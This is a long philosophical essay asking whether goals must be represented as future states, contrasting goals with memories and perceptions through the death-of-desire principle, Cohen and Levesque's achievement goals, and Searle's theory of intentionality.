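# Must Goals Be Represented as Future States? How Goals Differ from Memories and Perceptions

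## The question and the terms it needs

In psychology and the philosophy of mind, a goal is something that a person or an animal is set on bringing about. Psychologists often define having a goal as representing a future state that one is motivated to realise. This definition implies that the mind marks the wanted state as future, which is a stronger claim than that people do not try to change the past. The mind might do this, or it might register only that the state is not yet the case. It might also mark no time at all, in which case the goal would concern the future only through what it makes the person do.

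The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) illustrates wanting with a woman called Nora, who wants tea. We can extend the example to one particular cup, which she drinks at her kitchen table at four o'clock on Tuesday. On Monday she wants it, and she also expects it because she has tea most afternoons. By Tuesday lunchtime she intends to make it. At four she sees the cup in front of her, and on Wednesday she remembers drinking it. All these states concern the same event, but only some of them lead her to fill the kettle.

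Memory is of the past and perception is of the present, but thinking of an event as future is not enough to make the thought a goal. We also think of the events we expect as future. On Monday Nora both expects and wants the same future event, and if she only expected it, she might stay in her chair. Whether a goal must represent an event as future is a harder question, and answering it requires a few terms.

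### Content, attitude and fit

Philosophers call what a mental state represents its content, and the way a person holds that content her attitude. That Nora drinks tea is a content, and believing, perceiving, remembering, wanting and intending it are attitudes. The future could belong to the content of a goal or to the attitude, in which case wanting is directed at the future whatever its content. The answer depends a good deal on how finely one describes contents. All five attitudes can have the content "Nora drinks tea at four on Tuesday", while "Nora will drink tea" describes that event correctly on Monday but not on Wednesday.

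The word "goal" is also ambiguous. In *Motor Representation in Goal Ascription*, Sinigaglia and Butterfill (2016) use it for the outcome to which an action is directed, as distinct from the mental state that directs the action there. Here, the goal condition is the outcome (Nora's drinking tea), and the goal state is Nora's state of having that goal. On Monday, Nora is already in the goal state, although the goal condition is still in the future. Puzzles about how a goal can steer behaviour from a future that does not exist yet often come from confusing the two.

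Beliefs, desires and intentions have conditions of satisfaction, which are whatever has to be the case for the belief to be true, the desire fulfilled or the intention carried out. Intentions have the strictest conditions. If a neighbour walks in at four with a full pot of tea, Nora has what she wanted, but she has not carried out her intention to make tea herself.

Direction of fit concerns whether the mind or the world should change when the two don't match. If Nora believes there is tea in the tin and the tin is empty, she should drop the belief. If she wants there to be tea in the empty tin, the want isn't mistaken, and she can satisfy it by buying some. Beliefs, perceptions and memories should match the world, whereas the world should come to match desires and intentions. John Searle built a full theory of the mind's directedness on this contrast.

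Sinigaglia and Butterfill describe how the same kind of representation can serve both action and observation. When a person reaches for a ball, her motor system represents the outcome, her grasping the ball, and this sets off planning-like processes that predict how the movement will go. When she watches somebody else reach, a representation of the same outcome sets off much the same processes. If a prediction fails, the person reaching should correct her movement to suit the outcome, while the observer should correct her representation of the outcome to suit the movement. Sinigaglia and Butterfill acknowledge that their account of the observer is partly conjecture. If they are right, the difference between pursuing an outcome and attributing it to somebody else lies in how the motor system uses the representation, and their account does not require the outcome to be represented as happening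 at a different time in the two cases.

Wanting and intending also differ in commitment. *The Goal Concept* (Gollwitzer, 2018) describes the change from wanting to intending as turning a wish into a binding goal. In the model Gollwitzer developed with Heinz Heckhausen, a person weighs how desirable and feasible her wishes are, settles on one, plans, acts, and then evaluates the result. *Goals* (Gollwitzer, 2000), an encyclopedia entry, says that a person who contrasts a desired future with the obstacles in her present commits herself if she thinks she can reach that future, and otherwise her commitment weakens. So psychologists tend to use "goal" more narrowly than philosophers use "desire". Nora can wish on Wednesday that she had drunk coffee instead, but she cannot have that as a goal in Gollwitzer's sense.

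Two more terms come from the study of memory. Episodic memory is recalling a particular event from one's own life, as when Nora recalls Tuesday's cup of tea and the rain on the window. Knowing that she usually drinks tea on Tuesdays is a different kind of memory. Episodic future thinking is imagining a particular event that may happen to one. Nora can imagine an event she doesn't want, or even one she dreads. It seems she can also want tea without picturing herself drinking it. The experimental work bears on how often people imagine an event without wanting it, or want something without imagining it.

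### Why a goal seems to need representing

Nora gets up at ten to four, and the natural explanation is the tea. But at ten to four there is no cup of tea, and causes come before their effects. Ramnerö and Törneke (2014), in *On Having a Goal*, give this as a reason why goals make behaviour analysts uneasy. (Behaviour analysis is the tradition, descended from B. F. Skinner, that explains behaviour by its consequences in the past.)

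One way out is to explain goal-directed behaviour without appeal to anything in the agent's mind. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) tried this in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, at the start of cybernetics, the study of control in machines and organisms. They considered only a system's inputs and outputs. On their account, behaviour is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a "final condition" in which the system reaches a definite correlation, in space or time, with some other object or event. The typical mechanism is negative feedback, in which the system uses signals from the goal to reduce the gap between where it is and where it would have to be. One of their examples is a target-seeking torpedo. They stated explicitly that this does not require a cause later than its effect, an idea they blamed for purpose's bad name in science.

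The feedback account works well when the target already exists, as when a torpedo follows signals from a ship. But suppose that Nora goes to the tin for tea and finds it empty. She was still looking for tea, though there was none to send her signals. The philosopher Israel Scheffler raised this problem of the missing goal-object against the feedback account. It belongs with a wider difficulty that Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, calls the problem of failure. Theories that identify a goal from a record of successes struggle with goals that a system rarely or never reaches. Rosenblueth and colleagues themselves describe a machine with badly damped feedback that overshoots its target, swings back too far, and misses.

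Failure also makes it hard to say what the goal was. In Scheffler's example, as Tugby reports it, a cat crouches at a mousehole from which nothing emerges. The crouching fits the goal of catching a mouse, but it also fits the goal of catching a bird, and the cat's visible behaviour doesn't show which goal it has. One can reply that the cat would have pounced if a mouse had appeared. Tugby argues that the obvious ways of turning this reply into a definition either have counterexamples or are uninformative. He recommends treating goal-directedness as a real property of certain systems, perhaps a kind of power, instead of trying to reduce it to patterns of behaviour.

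A representation would address all these problems. It exists at ten to four, so it can help cause Nora to get up. It can be about tea even if there is no tea. And its content determines what the goal is, so a cat that represents a mouse is after a mouse.

On Skinner's analysis, which Ramnerö and Törneke quote, there is no current goal to take into account when a man says he is looking for his glasses. He means that he will stop what he is doing once he finds them, or that behaving this way has turned up glasses before. This explains Nora and her tin fairly well, but it deals poorly with goals that nobody has ever reached. Ramnerö and Törneke, who are sympathetic to Skinner, give the example of world peace themselves.

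They also object to calling a goal a representation. They argue that the future has no objective features, so a goal has nothing to *re-present* and there is no standard of truth by which to judge it. The first objection relies too heavily on the prefix. If Nora falsely believes that the tin is full, she represents tea that was never in it, so a representation can have content without an existing object. Direction of fit answers the second objection, because Nora's want is not the kind of state that is true or false. When people call her goal unrealistic, they are judging whether she can bring it about, and present facts bear on that.

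So the case for representation is fairly good, though not a proof. But it supports only part of the usual definition. It requires something in Nora at ten to four to be about tea that may never exist, and a representation that left out the time would meet that requirement.

### What psychologists write into the definition

Andrew Elliot and James Fryer complained in 2008 that researchers seldom define "goal". Drawing on the literature, they defined it as a "cognitive representation of a future object" that the person or animal is committed to reaching or avoiding, in a definition Ramnerö and Törneke quote at length. They add that a "future image" guides goal-directed behaviour and causally influences what the organism does now. *A goal-centric outlook on learning*, a cognitive-science review by Molinaro and Collins (2023), similarly defines goals as "representations of future states an agent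 is motivated to realize". The International Encyclopedia of Communication's *Goals, Cognitive Aspects of* (2008) instead defines a goal as the state itself, a "future state of affairs" that a person wishes to attain or maintain. By this definition, even the goal of keeping things as they are is a future state.

Other definitions leave the future out. Noba's *Motives and Goals*, a chapter for psychology students, calls a goal "the cognitive representation of a desired state" and credits Ayelet Fishbach and Melissa Ferguson (2007), among others. The omission may not be deliberate, because the chapter then describes a goal as our idea of how we would like things to turn out, which refers to the future. *Goal Setting in Exercise and Physical Activity*, an expert statement for Exercise and Sports Science Australia, uses the phrase "a desirable endpoint or future state", apparently treating the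 two terms as interchangeable.

It can make a difference with goals that have no finish. Noba's example is eating healthily, which a person never fully completes. Gollwitzer's examples are what he calls identity goals, such as being a great father or a great scientist. He describes the wanted identity as a "desired end state", but he also holds that nobody fully attains such a goal and that pursuing it takes a lifetime. It is hard to say which future state a man represents when his goal is to be a great father. He might represent a long stretch of future conduct, or equally a standard that he applies to whatever he is doing today.

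More importantly, the definitions that do mention the future are ambiguous. "A representation of a future state" can mean either a representation of a state that happens to be future or a representation of a state *as* future. A childhood photograph of somebody who later becomes president is a photograph of a future president, but it doesn't show her as one. If Molinaro and Collins mean the first, weaker reading, they are almost certainly right, but they have taken no position on how the mind marks time. Elliot and Fryer's talk of a future image leans towards the second, stronger reading, though the wording is not an argument for it.

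### Three claims about the future

Three claims are worth keeping apart:

- The future-content claim: a goal state represents its condition as lying in the future. What Nora wants is that she *will* drink tea.
- The non-actuality claim: one cannot have as a goal what one represents as already the case. Nora cannot make it her goal to have tea on the table while she sees it standing there.
- The function claim: the future enters through what a goal state does, and need not be part of its content. Nora's state has the content that she drinks tea, and what makes it a goal is its role in getting her to the kettle.

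None of these follows from the fact that action can only affect what comes later, which is true of anything that has effects. Rosenblueth and colleagues mention an amoeba that simply follows the source it reacts to. Its movements affect only what happens later, but that is no reason to think it represents anything as happening later.

They contrast the amoeba with a cat that runs towards where the mouse is going to be. They say that this predictive behaviour requires the animal to discriminate time as well as space. But the cat is forecasting the mouse's path, and a forecast is a kind of belief. Likewise, Nora fills the kettle because she believes that the water will boil. An agent can therefore need to think a lot about the future to reach a goal without the goal itself having a future content, so evidence of planning does not settle whether goals must be represented as future states.

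The claims do not follow from one another either. Suppose Nora is carrying a full cup and her goal is to keep it level. She represents it as level over the next few steps, which is a future content, but she also represents it as level now. So the future-content claim could be true of every goal while the non-actuality claim was false of some. (Defenders of the non-actuality claim can answer that she wants the later levelness, which she does not yet have.) Conversely, Nora might represent tea on the table, with no time attached, and represent the table as bare. She then takes her goal not to be the case, but does not represent it as future. The difference between "not the case" and "still to come" is clearer in desires that no action could fulfil. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the desire never to have been born. Many theorists would call that a wish, and it is certainly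 not a goal, but its object is neither actual nor future.

The function claim fits most naturally with the theory of desire that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as the most widely held. On this theory, to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes likely to bring it about. In one variant, desires are states whose function is to produce such actions. Neither version specifies the time of what is desired. The function claim conflicts with the future-content claim if that claim is about what any goal *must* contain, but it is compatible with the more modest thesis that human goals do in fact have future contents. It also does not imply the non-actuality claim, because a state could keep performing its function after its condition was met, as with the level cup.

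*In search of a principled theory of the 'value' of knowledge* also supports the function claim, arguing that goals and beliefs are the same kind of representation put to different uses, so one visual image can serve as a belief about how things are or as a goal. One reason it gives is that goals and beliefs must be able to match, because otherwise an agent could never believe that her goal was satisfied. If what Nora wanted on Monday was that she *will* drink tea, her belief at four o'clock that she *is* drinking tea has a different content, and we need to explain how she recognises that her goal has been fulfilled.

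A defender of future contents can say that the two contents match because both concern Tuesday at four. This seems right, but the match depends only on the date, which Nora's memory on Wednesday also includes. To represent the tea as *future*, she must also place that date after now, and the defender has left out this part of the content to get the match.

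## Whether we can want only what we do not have

An argument in Plato's *Symposium* might show that goals must have future contents, which psychologists' definitions do not. After the playwright Agathon gives a speech praising Love as young and beautiful, Socrates asks him whether Love desires the thing he loves, and whether he has it while he desires it. Agathon says that Love probably does not have it. Socrates thinks that Love necessarily lacks it, since nobody who is already tall would want to be tall.

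Socrates then considers the objection that healthy people say they want health, and so seem to want something they have (200b–d). He replies that a healthy man has his health at present whether he wants it or not, so there is no point in wanting it. The man means that he wants to keep his health in the future, and he does not yet have his future health, so he too desires something he lacks. Socrates goes on to conclude that Love, who desires beauty, must lack it.

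Socrates brings in the future only to defend the principle that we lack whatever we want. A healthy man who wants health seems to be a counterexample, so Socrates redescribes him as wanting to be healthy in the future. He does not need to redescribe what a sick man wants, and he gives no reason to think that the sick man represents health as future. Socrates's reason for redescribing the healthy man's want also applies too widely. If it is pointless to want what one has whether one wants it or not, it should be equally pointless to want what one will get whether one wants it or not. But Nora can want Tuesday to be sunny even though her wanting makes no difference to the weather.

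Descartes made the reference to the future explicit. In article 57 of *The Passions of the Soul* (1649), he says that we can desire to get a good we do not have or to avoid an evil that may come, but also simply to keep a good we already have. He takes it as evident that desire concerns the future in all these cases. In article 86 he defines desire as an agitation of the soul that disposes it to will, for the future, things it represents as agreeable. In this wording "for the future" modifies the willing, and the soul represents the things only as agreeable. That would make the future part of the attitude rather than the content.

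Other philosophers in the same tradition mention only absence. Thomas Aquinas says that the object of sensual desire is a pleasant good considered as absent, and compares this with memory, whose object is something considered as past. Thomas Hobbes holds that desire and love are the same thing, except that by "desire" we always signify that the object is absent. For John Locke, desire is the uneasiness a person feels in the absence of something whose present enjoyment would delight her. Lauria and Deonna (2017), in *The Nature of Desire*, cite all these philosophers for a single "dogma", that we cannot desire what is already actual. In their example, someone who wants to climb Mount Etna stops wanting to once she has climbed it. But something can be absent without being in the future, like the tea that Nora drank yesterday.

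### The death of desire

Lauria (2017), in *The ‘Guise of the Ought-to-Be’*, a chapter of the same volume, calls the dogma the death of desire principle. According to this principle, a desire for a state of affairs ends once the person represents that state as obtaining, for instance by believing or perceiving that it does. In Lauria's example, Sam wants to see Niagara Falls and Mary takes him there. As they admire the view, Sam says he wants to see Niagara Falls. Mary is astonished, because he is already seeing them. He might want to go on seeing them, but Lauria counts that as a different desire.

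The principle concerns what Sam takes to be the case, and he may be wrong. If he mistook a smaller waterfall for Niagara, his desire to see Niagara would end even though he had not seen it. If he looked at Niagara without recognising it, he would still want to see it. The principle does not mention the future. Lauria, who revives the Austrian philosopher Alexius Meinong's view of desire, notes that Meinong took the principle to mean that we desire future and contingent states of affairs. Lauria says he understands it differently.

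Lauria uses the principle to test theories of what desire is. These theories' explanations of why Sam's desire ends may show what part the future plays in desire.

On the evaluative theory, to desire something is to represent it as good. This theory has trouble explaining why Sam's desire ends when he arrives, since the view may seem just as good to him then. Some evaluations even require believing that their object is actual. To be happy that Mary is on his side, for example, Sam has to believe that she is. An evaluative theorist can reply that desire is a special kind of evaluation that ends when we get what we want. Lauria calls this ad hoc, since nothing about being an evaluation explains why it should end then.

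The motivational theory, on which to desire something is to be disposed to bring it about, seems better able to explain this. Lauria sets out the explanation its defenders can give. A person is disposed to bring something about only if she believes she could do something, at least in an ideal world, to bring it about. Nobody can bring about what is already the case. So once Sam believes he is seeing the Falls, he no longer believes he can bring this about, and he loses the disposition.

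Lauria rejects this explanation. He imagines that Othello has just had a gin and tonic and believes that he can travel back in time. Othello's belief that he had the drink then does not exclude the belief that he could act to bring this about. Lauria adds that Othello may still be disposed to have that very drink, since he would try to get it if he travelled back and wanted it again. But Othello does not want it now, because he has just had it. If the disposition remains after the desire has ended, they cannot be the same thing.

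The second part of this objection is less convincing than the first. Motivational theorists do appeal to what people would do in strange circumstances. They can say that Romeo, who wants to change the past, would try to change it if he thought he could. This changes only Romeo's belief about what he can do, not his desires. With Othello, we also have to suppose that he wants the drink again, and Lauria allows that this might be because, once back in the past, he would believe that he had not had it. But if Othello would go after the drink once he came to want it again, he is not yet disposed to go after it.

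The first part does show that the motivational explanation works only for people who believe they cannot bring about what is already the case. That belief is about what actions can affect, and it need not be part of what anyone wants.

Lauria also argues that the motivational theory is wrong about what satisfies a desire, and so cannot explain why desires end when people think they are satisfied. He takes the theory to imply that a desire is satisfied only through the person's own action. But Romeo gets what he wants if he meets Juliet by chance, just as Nora does if her neighbour brings the tea. A motivational theorist can accept that a chance meeting satisfies Romeo's desire, because a disposition to bring about a meeting can end when the meeting happens some other way.

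Lauria prefers a deontic theory, on which to desire something is to represent it as what ought to be. He means the "ought" of "cancer ought not to exist", which does not require any particular person to do anything. When Sam wants to see the Falls, the content of his desire is only that he sees them, and the "ought" belongs to how he represents that content. Lauria argues that a norm stops applying once it is satisfied, since it is odd to say both that Sam ought to answer a question now and that he has now answered it. If to desire something is to represent it as what ought to be, and to believe it is to represent it as actual, then desire and belief should exclude each other in the same way. He admits apparent exceptions, such as a woman who wants to treat others with respect while believing that she does. But she also still ought to, so norms and desires seem to have the same exceptions.

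Pineda-Oliva (2021) replies in *Defending the motivational theory of desire* that norms generally still apply when people comply with them. A rule against smoking in class, for example, applies even when nobody in the class is smoking. This seems right, and it means Lauria's analogy explains little beyond single, unrepeatable acts. Pineda-Oliva thinks the motivational theory needs no analogy. If he believes he has already talked to his boss about a pay rise, we should expect him not to be disposed to bring that conversation about.

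He also argues that the other theories cannot use this explanation and remain independent of the motivational theory. If an evaluative or deontic theorist puts the goodness or the "ought" into the attitude of desiring and explains that attitude by its causal role, the role will have to include moving the person to act and ending when she thinks she has succeeded. The motivational theory already gives desire this role.

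One alternative is to explain desire by how it feels. Daniel Friedrich, another contributor to Lauria and Deonna's volume, ties desire to felt need. Pineda-Oliva grants that this looks promising, since people may feel a need only for what they think they do not have, but he objects that someone asleep can want to visit Canada without feeling any such need. Friedrich also thinks desire requires the capacity to conceive of a gap between how the world is and how it could be, which matters more for the present question. A creature could conceive of such a gap without placing the better state later than the worse one.

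So none of these theories has to include the future in the content of desire. In each theory, the content of Sam's desire is that he sees Niagara Falls, whether he represents this as good, represents it as what ought to be, or is disposed to bring it about. If the motivational theory best explains why his desire ends, it supports the function claim.

### Wanting what one already has

Graham Oddie, who defends an evaluative theory in Lauria and Deonna's volume, thinks the principle is false of desire in general. He imagines Hillary Clinton winning the 2016 US presidential election. Once she knows the result, she stops campaigning and no longer wants to *become* the first female president, but she could naturally say that she is now what she most wants to *be*. The desire to become the first female president may end because a person can do so only once. Oddie also quotes a haiku in which Basho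 longs for Kyoto while in Kyoto, but concedes that the poem may be striking only because we think nobody can long for what they have.

Sam's remark at Niagara may be odd for a similar reason. "I want to see Niagara Falls" usually means that the speaker wants to get to see them, and Sam is already there. If Mary asked whether he would rather be somewhere else, he could answer that he was exactly where he wanted to be.

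Oddie solves this by separating two notions of desire. To have a *thin* desire for something is to prefer that it be so rather than not. A *prospective* desire is a thin desire held by someone who is to some degree uncertain whether the thing is or will be so. In his example, Héloise is an agnostic who hopes that God exists. One argument convinces her that God exists, and she is satisfied. Later another convinces her that God does not exist, and she is frustrated. She keeps her thin desire throughout because she always prefers that God exist, but her prospective desire ends as soon as she is certain either way. Oddie holds that prospective desires can lead to action when a person combines them with beliefs about what she can bring about.

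Pineda-Oliva objects that every desire is subject to the principle, and that Oddie makes it true of prospective desires merely by defining them that way. He also points out that a person who must choose between two things she dislikes can prefer one without desiring it. If Nora has to drink either stewed tea or cold tea, she may prefer the cold tea and want neither. This is a good objection to calling every preference a desire. His objection about definitions is also fair, though it does not show that the distinction is useless.

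Nora's tea raises another difficulty for Oddie's definition. At lunchtime on Tuesday, she may be quite certain that she will drink tea at four, because she intends to make it and nothing stands in her way. By the definition, she no longer has a prospective desire for the tea. But she still has the goal of drinking it, and she fills the kettle to achieve it. Being certain that something will happen does not end a goal the way being certain that it has happened does.

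The death of desire principle therefore needs the word "already", so that a goal ends when the person believes she already has what she wanted. If we describe what Nora wants as her drinking tea at four on Tuesday, she may have the same belief about it at lunchtime and at four, but at four she also believes that the time has come. This is a better argument for marking time than Plato's, because an agent who could not tell "it will happen" from "it has happened" would stop too early or carry on too long. But the mark could belong to the belief that ends the goal rather than to the goal itself.

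A prospective desire does not have to concern the future, despite its name. Héloise, for example, hopes that God exists, and if he does, he exists already.

### Achievement goals and maintenance goals

The computer scientists Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque built both absence and the future into a formal definition in *Intention Is Choice with Commitment* (1990). They model an agent's beliefs by the set of courses of events that she thinks possible, and her goals by the courses that she has chosen from that set. She believes whatever is true in every course she thinks possible, and she has as a goal whatever is true in every course she has chosen. They then define two further notions:

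- LATER p = ¬p ∧ ◇p. This says that p is false now but true at some later time.
- A-GOAL(x, p) = GOAL(x, LATER p) ∧ BEL(x, ¬p). This says that x has p as an *achievement goal* if x has the goal that p will be true later and believes that p is false now.

A *persistent* goal is an achievement goal that the agent does not give up before she believes either that p is true or that p will never be true.

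Let p be "Sam is seeing Niagara Falls". At home, Sam believes that p is false, and p becomes true later in every course he has chosen. At the Falls, he believes that p is true, so the second half of the definition of an achievement goal no longer holds. The first half also fails, because LATER p requires p to be false now, but p is now true in every course he thinks possible and therefore in every course he has chosen.

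Suppose instead that, before he leaves, Sam hears that every viewpoint has closed for good and concludes that he will never see the Falls. He then thinks that no course in which p comes true is possible, so he cannot choose one, and the goal ends here too. Both results follow from the rule that agents choose only among courses they think possible.

The definition puts LATER inside the goal, so it is a clear instance of the future-content claim. In the model, if Sam believes that p is false now, then p is false now in every course he can choose, so his goal has to concern p at another time. But the logic does not require that time to be later. If Sam did not know whether p had been true *earlier*, he could choose the courses in which it had been. Cohen and Levesque do not need such goals because their subject is intention and action. Their formulas also describe Sam from the outside, so he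 could satisfy them without having any mental representation that corresponds to LATER.

They distinguish achievement goals from maintenance goals, which concern what the agent already believes to be true, and set maintenance goals aside. The Niagara example shows how a maintenance goal would work. Sam arrives at four o'clock and wants to see the Falls until five. At four he believes that he sees the Falls (p), but he does not believe that p will be true at every moment from four until five (q), because fog may come down at half past. He thinks some possible courses of events include an unbroken hour of seeing the Falls and others do not, and he can choose the ones that do. So he can have q as a goal while believing that p is true now.

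This is not an achievement goal, because Sam does not believe that q is false either. The non-actuality claim therefore fits Sam's example only if it requires that he not already take the unbroken hour to be a fact, without requiring that he take it to be false.

Plato would say that Sam really wants only the minutes still to come. That may be true of Sam, but it fits other maintenance goals less well. Suppose Nora is fasting from breakfast until five. By three o'clock, most of her fast is past. If she then remembered that she had absent-mindedly eaten a biscuit at eleven, she would think she had failed, even if she ate nothing more before five. Her goal condition is the whole fast, including the morning. She can now affect only the last two hours, but that limit on her actions is no reason to remove the morning from her goal.

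Similarly, Pineda-Oliva says that a man who has been healthy so far has not yet satisfied his desire for a long and healthy life. The desire is only "being satisfied", so it can continue without breaking the death of desire principle. This answer works for anything that takes a definite time to complete. Pineda-Oliva also applies it to the desire to treat others with respect, but it is hard to say what would complete that. If nothing would, the principle is true of this desire only because the person never forms the belief that should end it.

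Pineda-Oliva treats the love of chocolate differently, classing it as a liking that produces one desire after another. Each desire ends when the person eats chocolate, although someone who loves it seems to go on wanting it however often she eats it.

Some maintenance goals may not need to represent a stretch of time. Nora's goal of keeping her cup level could apply to the cup at each moment, much as a thermostat's set point applies to the room's current temperature.

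### Wishes and hopes about the past

Even if people cannot want what they take to be already so, it doesn't follow that they must represent what they want as future. On Monday Nora told her neighbour that his tea was undrinkable, and on Tuesday she wishes she had kept quiet. She represents her keeping quiet as not actual, because she knows she spoke, but she also represents it as something that would have happened on Monday. Or suppose she posted a job application that was due yesterday, and she hopes it arrived yesterday. She doesn't represent its arrival as actual, because she doesn't know whether it arrived, but she does represent it as past.

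In the second case, she hopes that the letter arrived. She may also want things in the future, such as to learn that it arrived or to get the job, but these are different from what she hopes for. If a clerk told her wrongly that the letter came in time, she would have the good news, but what she had hoped for would not have happened.

The usual reply is that these states are a wish and a hope, while the principle is about desires or goals. Lauria and Deonna report that Sabine Döring and Bahadir Eker's chapter draws such a distinction. Someone may think it would have been good for Mozart to live longer, but she wishes this rather than desires it. Döring and Eker start their chapter by assuming that desires differ from states such as wishes and hopes, because they think the difference is clear enough. Descartes makes a similar division, treating our attitude to a past good as regret, a kind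 of sadness. English verbs seem to mark the difference too.

Whether the reply helps depends on why wishes and hopes are supposed to differ from desires. If the reason is that their objects can be past, the reply is circular, because it relies on the conclusion that desires concern the future. Another reason, which does not mention time, is that Nora believes what she wishes for is impossible. In Cohen and Levesque's model, this rules out her wish as a desire, because she thinks there is no possible course of events in which she kept quiet on Monday. It does not rule out her hope, since for all she knows the letter arrived.

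A second reason is that neither state moves her to act. Philosophers disagree about this even for wishes. Lauria reports that some take desires to change the past as counterexamples to the motivational theory, while others defend the theory by appealing to what the person would do if she believed she could succeed. But suppose Nora's states do count as a wish and a hope because they don't lead to action. Then her hope for a sunny Tuesday is not a goal either, although Tuesday is in the future. So the distinction between pursuing and merely hoping depends on what the state does, as the function claim says, and does not match the distinction between future and past.

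The reply is more plausible for goals than for desires, because a goal in Gollwitzer's sense requires commitment, and people do not commit themselves to outcomes they think they cannot affect. Nora believes that she cannot affect the past, so the letter's arrival yesterday will not be one of her goals. But her belief about what she can affect explains this, and the goal state itself does not have to represent its condition as future.

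People who believe they can affect the past might have goals about it. In *Bringing About the Past* (1964), Michael Dummett imagines a tribe whose young men travel for two days, hunt lions for two days, and take two days to return. Their chief dances for all six days to make them brave. During the last two days, he is dancing so that they will have been brave in a hunt that is already over. We would ordinarily say he is wrong about what dancing can do. But their bravery explains his dancing just as tea explains Nora's trip to the kettle, and he knows the hunt is past. If this state of mind is possible, having a goal does not require representing its condition as future.

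### Past-directed desires and well-being

Philosophers who study well-being also discuss desires about the past. According to desire satisfactionism, a person benefits if and only if a state of affairs she desires obtains, whether or not she ever finds out. In *Desire Satisfaction and Temporal Well-Being*, Choo (2025) asks when she benefits if she has the desire at one time and its object obtains at another. Choo calls desires for past states of affairs "past-directed." For example, Helen sang karaoke well as a student but did not care how well she sang. At fifty she has taken up singing seriously, and when she looks at old photographs of those evenings, she wants to have sung well, though she doesn't know whether she did.

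Choo argues that Helen benefits at fifty, when she has the desire. Gary's case is different. At twenty-one he wants to live in Japan, but he has lost all interest by the time his company sends him there at thirty. Choo thinks that living in Japan does not benefit him at either age. The main views in the debate disagree about these cases, in which the person has the desire only before or only after its object obtains:

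| View | When a past-directed desire benefits the person | When a future-directed desire benefits the person |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted time-of-desire | When she has the desire | When she has the desire |
| Time-of-object | When the object obtains | When the object obtains |
| Later-time | When she has the desire | When the object obtains |
| Fusion | At the two times taken together | At the two times taken together |
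| No-future time-of-desire (Choo) | When she has the desire | Never |
| Concurrentism | Never | Never |

Choo defends the no-future view with two principles. A person benefits at a time only if she has the relevant desire at that time, and only if every condition for the benefit has held by then. Helen meets both requirements at fifty. Gary never does, because at twenty-one he has not yet lived in Japan and at thirty he no longer wants to. Choo acknowledges that not everyone shares these intuitions about Helen and Gary.

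Concurrentism implies that Helen does not benefit, but not that she lacks the desire. This is only weak evidence about goals, because a theory of well-being can use any favourable attitude, and Helen can no longer change how she sang. But these philosophers clearly do not restrict "desire" to the future, so anyone who does needs to argue for that restriction.

The debate also raises a problem for the death of desire principle. Suppose Helen learns from a recording that she sang well. According to the principle, she then stops wanting to have sung well. If she benefits only while she has the desire, her benefit ends as soon as she learns that she got what she wanted. Oddie similarly says it would be strange to base well-being on satisfied desires if there were no such desires. His thin desires allow Helen's benefit to continue, because she still prefers having sung well to having sung badly.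 Neither this preference nor the desire she had before finding the recording is a goal.

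## How theories of intentionality separate wanting, remembering and perceiving

Helen probably remembers her karaoke evenings, and she also wants to have sung well at them. Both states concern the same past events, so the timing of those events cannot distinguish the memory from the desire. Plato's *Philebus*, a dialogue about pleasure, makes desire depend on memory, arguing that we could not want to drink if we remembered nothing.

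In the translation on Perseus, a digital library of classical texts, Socrates and Protarchus agree that a thirsty man is empty and wants to be filled with drink, so he wants the opposite of what he feels (34e–35d). To want this, he must have some grasp of what being filled is, which his body can't give him because it is empty. Socrates concludes that the soul must grasp it through memory, which he has defined a little earlier as the preservation of perception. He infers that strictly speaking the body never hungers or thirsts, because all desire belongs to the soul.

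Socrates also asks how a man who is empty for the first time could grasp fullness, and Protarchus answers that he could not. Yet newborn babies seem to get thirsty. In *Plato's Recollection Argument in the Philebus*, Iwata (2018) describes three ways of dealing with this problem. Most scholars take Plato to mean that babies do not want to drink until after their first feed. But in the *Laws*, Plato says that all animals desire food and drink from birth, and it is hard to see why a baby with no appetite would suck. Others think that babies remember how they were before they first became empty. Iwata objects that a body that simply stays full gives the soul nothing to perceive, so memory has nothing to preserve. Iwata instead thinks Plato credits us with an innate memory of being filled.

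On all three readings, desire gets its object from the past. Iwata summarizes Plato's view as saying that desire is the soul's anticipation of being refilled, which refers to the future. But the argument requires only that the man wants a condition opposite to the one his body is in. This premise is close to the non-actuality claim, and it does not specify when the opposite condition is to come about.

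The argument also suggests that desire and memory share content. Suppose that what the man remembers is that he *was* filled. If he took over this content unchanged and wanted it, he would want to have been filled earlier, which would not get him to drink. What he needs from memory is being filled, without the past tense. So the pastness of a memory is either no part of its content or a part that desire can leave out. (Plato probably exaggerates the role of memory. Sam had never seen Niagara Falls when he wanted to see them, so people can assemble the content of a desire from other things they know.)

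### Searle's scheme

Searle's *Intentionality* (1983) uses direction of fit, direction of causation and what he calls causal self-reference to distinguish states that can share a content. A state is causally self-referential if it can be satisfied only when it causes, or is caused by, what it represents. Kissine's *Direction of Fit* (2007) gives an example in which I intend to lift my arm, but somebody else lifts it with a rope and pulley. I have not carried out my intention, because it did not cause the movement.

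Searle also distinguishes two kinds of intention. Nora forms a *prior intention* before she acts, and she has an *intention in action* as she acts. The nearest everyday word for an intention in action is "trying".

On Tuesday at ten to four, Nora raises her arm to take the tea tin off a high shelf. The table below applies Searle's scheme to this event. The entries for perception and intention follow formulas in the University of Western Ontario's *The Basic Structure of Intentionality, Action & Meaning*, a set of course notes on a later chapter by Searle. The entry for memory has the same form. The verbs in the last column are meant to have no tense, like "make" in "two and two make four".

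| State | Direction of fit | Direction of causation | Causal requirement | What satisfies the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | Mind to world | None required | None | Nora raises her arm |
| Perception | Mind to world | World to mind | What she perceives must cause it | Her arm goes up, and this causes her experience of seeing it go up |
| Memory | Mind to world | World to mind | What she remembers must cause it | She raises her arm, and this causes her memory |
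| Desire | World to mind | None required | None | She raises her arm |
| Prior intention | World to mind | Mind to world | It must cause her action | She raises her arm, and this prior intention causes her to do so |
| Intention in action | World to mind | Mind to world | It must cause her movement | Her arm goes up, and this intention in action causes it to |

Searle's scheme orders mental states and their objects in time only through causation, without using the words "past" and "future". If causes come before their effects, Nora's prior intention must come before she raises her arm, and her memory must come afterwards. Belief and desire have no causal requirement, so the scheme leaves open when their objects occur. Nora can believe on Monday or on Wednesday that she raises her arm at ten to four on Tuesday, and the scheme allows her to want it on either day too. To rule out her wanting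 it on Wednesday, we would have to add something like the death of desire principle.

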